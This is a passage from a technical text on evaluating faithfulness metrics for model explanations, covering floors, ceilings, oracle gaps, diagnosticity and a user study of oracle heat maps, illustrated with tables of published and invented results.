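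A mismatch in the removal rule can be hard to notice. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) studies two common scores for image explanations. The insertion curve records how close the model's output is to the original as the evaluator adds pixels, most important first. The paper's deletion curve records how far the output has moved as the evaluator removes pixels, least important first. If the removal rule is the same, removing the 60 least important pixels out of 100 leaves the same image as adding the 40 most important, so the areas under the two curves add up to 1 and contain the same information. In practice, researchers usually blur the missing pixels for insertion and set them to zero for deletion. With these curves, any disagreement between the two scores comes entirely from the removal rule.

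Møller and colleagues also define a label-blind ceiling, the ordering with the largest area under the insertion curve. If the best set of n + 1 units always contains the best set of n, this ordering gives the best subset at every budget, so one search is enough. The earlier example with two coin flips and a third feature does not meet this condition, so an evaluator needs separate ceilings for rankings and subsets in that case.

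An image has too many pixels for an exact search, so the search is replaced by a network trained on unlabelled images to produce good orderings. The scores of these orderings are lower bounds on the highest possible score. The evaluator can reduce the computation needed to score an ordering by checking the curve at random points. For a curve between 0 and 1, the error bound guarantees that 200 points give the area to within 0.1 at least 96 percent of the time, however many pixels the image has.

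### Reading a results table

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 questions with ten passages each and measures subset accuracy with a budget of three. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the model reads | Role | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three random passages | Floor | 0.55 |
| Three passages chosen by the attribution | Explanation under test | 0.62 |
| All ten passages | Label-blind ceiling | 0.70 |
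| Three passages chosen using the correct answer | Label-aware oracle | 0.95 |

The attribution scores 0.07 above the random floor and the oracle scores 0.40 above it, so the attribution closes 0.07 / 0.40 = 17.5 percent of the gap between the floor and the oracle. The full input scores 0.15 above the floor, so the attribution closes 0.07 / 0.15 = 47 percent of that gap. Normalised AOPC uses the same calculation, but with the worst ordering in place of the random floor. An author could make the same attribution look poor or fairly good by reporting only one of these percentages.

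Both percentages are sensitive to small errors, especially the one calculated from the smaller gap. If the floor had been 0.53 or 0.57, both within the margin of error for 1,000 questions, the attribution would have closed 53 or 38 percent of the gap to the full input, respectively.

A method with a larger raw gain can also close a smaller share of its gap. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) uses the same ratio for rules that choose which language model should answer each question. On mathematics problems, one rule raised accuracy by 12.0 points and closed 91 percent of the 13.2-point gap to a perfect choice of model. On science questions, another rule raised accuracy by 13.1 points but closed only 59 percent of a 22.2-point gap. Readers therefore need the raw scores as well as the percentage.

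Neither percentage measures faithfulness, because both are calculated from accuracy. Suppose the model always gave the same answer from the selected passages as from all ten, right or wrong. Its accuracy would then be exactly 0.70, which closes 100 percent of the gap to the full input but only 37.5 percent of the gap to the oracle. An accuracy above 0.70 would mean that the selected passages had changed some of the answers they were supposed to explain.

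An accuracy of 0.70 doesn't prove that the answers stayed the same. The model could be right on a different 70 percent of the questions, with as few as 40 percent of all questions answered correctly both times. A search engine that doesn't use the model might select passages that give an accuracy of 0.66. This would close 73 percent of the gap to the full input, although the search engine's ranking contains no information about the model.

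To test faithfulness, the evaluator can fill the same kind of table with a score based on the model's original answer, such as comprehensiveness. The floor is again the average score for three random passages, and the ceiling is the best score among the 120 possible sets. Neither uses the correct answer.

### When the full input is a fair ceiling

By Lemma 2, no selection made without access to the correct answer can, on average, beat an ideal reader of the full input. So if the model uses its input well, its accuracy when given all ten passages is a reasonable upper bound for an attribution made without the answer.

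Many models fall short of this ideal. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) measures how far accuracy falls when part of the input is hidden, and notes that the result can be negative because accuracy sometimes rises. An evaluator can check for this by testing selections made without using the label, such as the search engine's top three passages or random sets of seven. If one of them gives higher accuracy than all ten passages together, by more than chance would explain, accuracy on the full input is not an upper bound.

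The full input can also be too high a ceiling, because it has a budget of ten. If many questions require facts from four passages, there may be no label-blind selection of three that comes close to 0.70, and 47 percent would then understate how well the attribution did within its budget. In both situations, a better reference is the best label-blind rule that the evaluator can develop on other questions with the same budget of three.

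The full input always scores 0 on sufficiency, but under the usual definition a subset that makes the model more confident scores better, so 0 is not the best possible score.

### Choosing a floor

A random subset shows what a selection can score without any information about the model. It should be the same size as the explanation, because any three passages out of ten may preserve much of the output. The evaluator can average over all 120 subsets of three from ten passages, but has to sample when inputs are longer.

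Beating a random selection does not prove that a selection helps. In *BehaviorBench*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the decisions of anonymous traders on a prediction market. A profile summarising the trader's own past behaviour improved predictions of the trader's final position, while a random trader's profile did worse, so the gain didn't come just from giving the model more text. For individual trades, the trader's own profile again did much better than a random one, but the model did better still with the recent trading history and no profile.

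Another reference point, which needs no random sampling, is the same explanation with its ranking reversed. For example, attribution scores of 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 become 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, subtract the reversed version's score from the original's to get the *Quality Gap Estimate*. If the original does much better than its reverse, most other rankings probably score between the two. If the difference is close to zero, the explanation is supposed to be about average.

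The test used two small datasets, with nine and ten features, for which every possible ranking could be scored (3,628,800 for ten features). On the larger dataset, the estimate put 85 percent of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original metric, a Kendall correlation of 0.70. On the smaller one, the correlation was 0.74. Subtracting the average score of random rankings needed more than six random rankings to work as well, which takes several times as much computation. The estimate offered almost no advantage on a metric whose scores vary widely between runs.

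The comparison put random rankings at an unnecessary disadvantage. Random rankings can change the order of an input's explanations only if each explanation gets its own, because using the same ones for every explanation subtracts the same number from each score. Reusing them is therefore a simple improvement, and the Quality Gap Estimate is most useful when even a few extra scores would take a lot of compute.

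Redundant inputs can also make the estimate misleading. In the earlier OR model, 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄), the ranking x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁ has the best possible sufficiency, because its top two inputs preserve the full output. The reversed ranking starts with x₁ and x₃, which preserve it equally well. The two rankings get the same score, so the estimate is 0 and an optimal explanation looks average. When the metric is an AOPC, the estimate equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the difference that Zhou and Shah's beam search maximised.

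### Testing the metric on explanations of known quality

Floors and ceilings are informative only if the metric gives better explanations better scores. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measure this with *diagnosticity*, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

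To estimate it, they needed pairs in which one explanation was very likely to be more faithful than the other, so they paired explanations from LIME, occlusion and gradient-based methods with random scores for the same text. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The table shows averages over three text datasets for two models, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

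| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (whether the prediction rises steadily as words return) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

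The last metric scores far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, mostly because of ties. Removing one word seldom changes a decision, so both explanations usually score 0, and a tie counts against the metric. This is also one of the metrics on which Zhou and Shah proved that occlusion is optimal for two classes.

The 77 percent for comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by no more than the chance that a pair is in the wrong order. If a fifth of the explanations produced by a method were less faithful than random scores, a perfect metric would agree with only 80 percent of the pairs. The test is also easy, since evaluators usually want to compare two reasonable methods rather than a method with noise.

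*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates pairs of explanations for which we should know which one is more faithful. It edits two copies of a language model, mostly by putting new facts in the prompt, so that one copy treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second, even though their answers are the same.

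They tested seven metrics for explanations written in words, using four tasks and two models. Only one metric, which rewords part of the model's written reasoning and measures the effect on its answer, scored above 0.50 on all four tasks with both models. Its lead over 0.50 was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. Another metric replaces the written reasoning with dots. In the fact-checking task, its diagnosticity was 0.82 for a Qwen model and 0.28 for a Gemma model. Ties again affected the result. The 0.82 fell to 0.01 when the metric recorded only whether the Qwen model's answer changed, instead of how much the answer's probability changed.

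This method depends on the edits working, so Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the faithful explanation was easier for the edited model to predict than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was in the fact-checking task, but less than half the time in an analogy task, so low scores there may reflect failed edits. For explanations that select inputs, planted ground truth can provide similar pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations.

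Zheng and colleagues use a series of explanations instead of pairs. They start with one from an established method, add increasing amounts of random noise to its scores, and check whether a metric ranks the versions from least to most noisy. They expect noise to make the explanation worse, but they don't know that the original is correct. If the original were no better than random, even this ranking would be uncertain.

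The next table shows the correlation between the expected order and the order given by each of three metrics that remove the top-ranked pixels. The signs are reversed from the original, so 1 means the expected order and −1 means its exact opposite. The starting explanations came from Grad-CAM and a version of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

| Metric | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
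|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the damaged Grad-CAM explanations on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order. F-Fidelity did better on all four, though not perfectly. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, then never removes a larger share than the copy met in training. (The copy is a new scoring model, so any ceiling has to come from it too.)

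When the metrics kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, all three gave the right order on these images. Plain removal also worked about as well as F-Fidelity on two text datasets. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how fast a model's accuracy falls as more of its input is randomly masked. If accuracy falls slowly, a simple metric may be enough.

F-Fidelity also proves a result that could help evaluators choose a budget. Suppose the units fall into tiers, every unit in a tier is equally important, and the explanation ranks the tiers correctly. As the budget grows, the F-Fidelity score for removal rises until the budget reaches the size of the top tier, and it eventually falls. An evaluator could use the turning point as the budget instead of taking a length from human annotations. Real inputs rarely have such clear tiers, so the turning point would be only a guide.

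### What a gap can diagnose

Two methods can close the same share of a gap for different reasons. Hu studies systems that generate five answers to a question and then pick one. By default the system uses the first answer, and a case is *recoverable* if that answer is wrong but one of the others is right. The gain from picking is

gain = P(recoverable and evidence available) × q − P(already correct and evidence available) × h.

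Among cases where the method has usable evidence, q is the share of recoverable cases that it fixes, and h, the *harm*, is the share of correct answers that it spoils. *Coverage* is how often the method has usable evidence. Hu separately measures the *fidelity* of the evidence, which is how well its verdicts on candidate answers agree with the correct labels. Fidelity here means accuracy, not faithfulness to a model.

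On 2,888 attempts at programming problems, the first answer was right 72.3 percent of the time, and at least one of the five answers was right 84.1 percent of the time. That left 339 recoverable cases, in which the first answer was wrong but at least one of the other four was right.

| How the system picks an answer | Cases fixed | Cases spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests supplied with the problem | 235 | 0 | 8.1 points |
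| A language model as judge | 199 | 98 | 3.5 points |
| Generated tests | 80 | 2 | 2.7 points |

The judge and the generated tests had similar net gains but opposite weaknesses. The judge fixed more than half of the recoverable cases, then lost much of the benefit by replacing correct answers. The generated tests did almost no harm, but they provided usable evidence in only 36 percent of cases. Their verdicts on individual programs were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the supplied tests.

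On a set of science questions, 18 of 594 cases were recoverable. The judge fixed five of them and made 15 correct answers wrong. Even a perfect judge could have gained only 3 percentage points, so a larger gain would have required better or more varied answers to choose from.

The same accounting works for passages if the default is to read all ten. If the oracle in the invented table is right on every question that the full input gets right, then 25 of every 100 questions are recoverable. The attribution's score of 62 might come from fixing 5 wrong answers and spoiling 13 right ones, or from fixing 15 and spoiling 23. The second attribution is better at finding passages that correct an error, but it more often omits evidence that the model needs. It is a worse explanation of the original answers because its passages change at least 38 of them, compared with at least 18 for the first.

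Some of the 25 recoverable questions may be recoverable only through label leakage, so a developer can't use the gap to a label-aware oracle to measure how much passage selection could improve.

An oracle can also help show why a model fails. Yang and colleagues give their models stronger structured information than the ordinary inputs contain. If accuracy rises, they attribute the earlier errors to *interface failure*, in which the input presented useful evidence badly. If accuracy stays low, the cause may be *observability failure*, in which the evidence is absent. For example, a trader may have sold for private reasons that no trading record would reveal. Ambiguous labels could also keep accuracy low.

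In the bridge case, the right year might be in a badly formatted table, or it might be missing from all ten passages. An evaluator can test the first possibility by rewriting the table clearly without adding any facts. If the model then answers correctly, the formatting caused the error.

A label-aware oracle can score high by hiding contrary evidence, so a low score is more informative than a high one. If an exhaustive search finds no set of three passages that leads the model to the right answer, no method of choosing three of these passages will fix the error. The evaluator then has to look for better passages, present the passages differently, allow more than three, or change the model.

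### Whether people benefit from an oracle explanation

A large gap suggests that an explanation could score much better, but a higher score may not make the explanation more helpful to its users. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 43 people with some machine learning experience. In one task, participants judged which of two image classifiers was more likely to be right about whether a picture contained a bus or train. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's answer.

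Some participants saw no explanations, and others saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an artificial oracle. The researchers designed the oracle's highlighting to always reveal the right choice of classifier. In the blurring task, the highlighting gave strong hints. For example, scattered highlights meant the classifier had found no bus or train, and that blurring would not change its answer.

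| Task | No explanation | Oracle shown in training and test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better classifier | 67.8% | 75.6% | 0.249 |
| Predicting the effect of blurring | 56.9% | 68.1% | 0.171 |

Neither improvement was statistically significant. With only about six people in each of its seven groups and margins of error around 10 points, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of the size it observed. It does show that participants failed to decode an explanation that contained the answer. They had 32 training examples from which to learn the oracle's rules, and using it perfectly in the first task would have given 100 percent accuracy.

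A neural network can learn such a code from thousands of examples, as L2X did with the positions of single pixels, but people may need to be told the rule. Participants who saw the oracle's maps during the test mostly described interpreting each image separately and gave widely varying accounts of what the highlights meant.

The oracle maps did help people describe the classifiers. One of the two classifiers often mistook cars for buses or trains, and 42 percent of participants with oracle maps mentioned this, compared with 17 percent of those without explanations. But in the blurring task, only 33 percent of participants with oracle maps noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, compared with 83 percent of those who had seen no maps.
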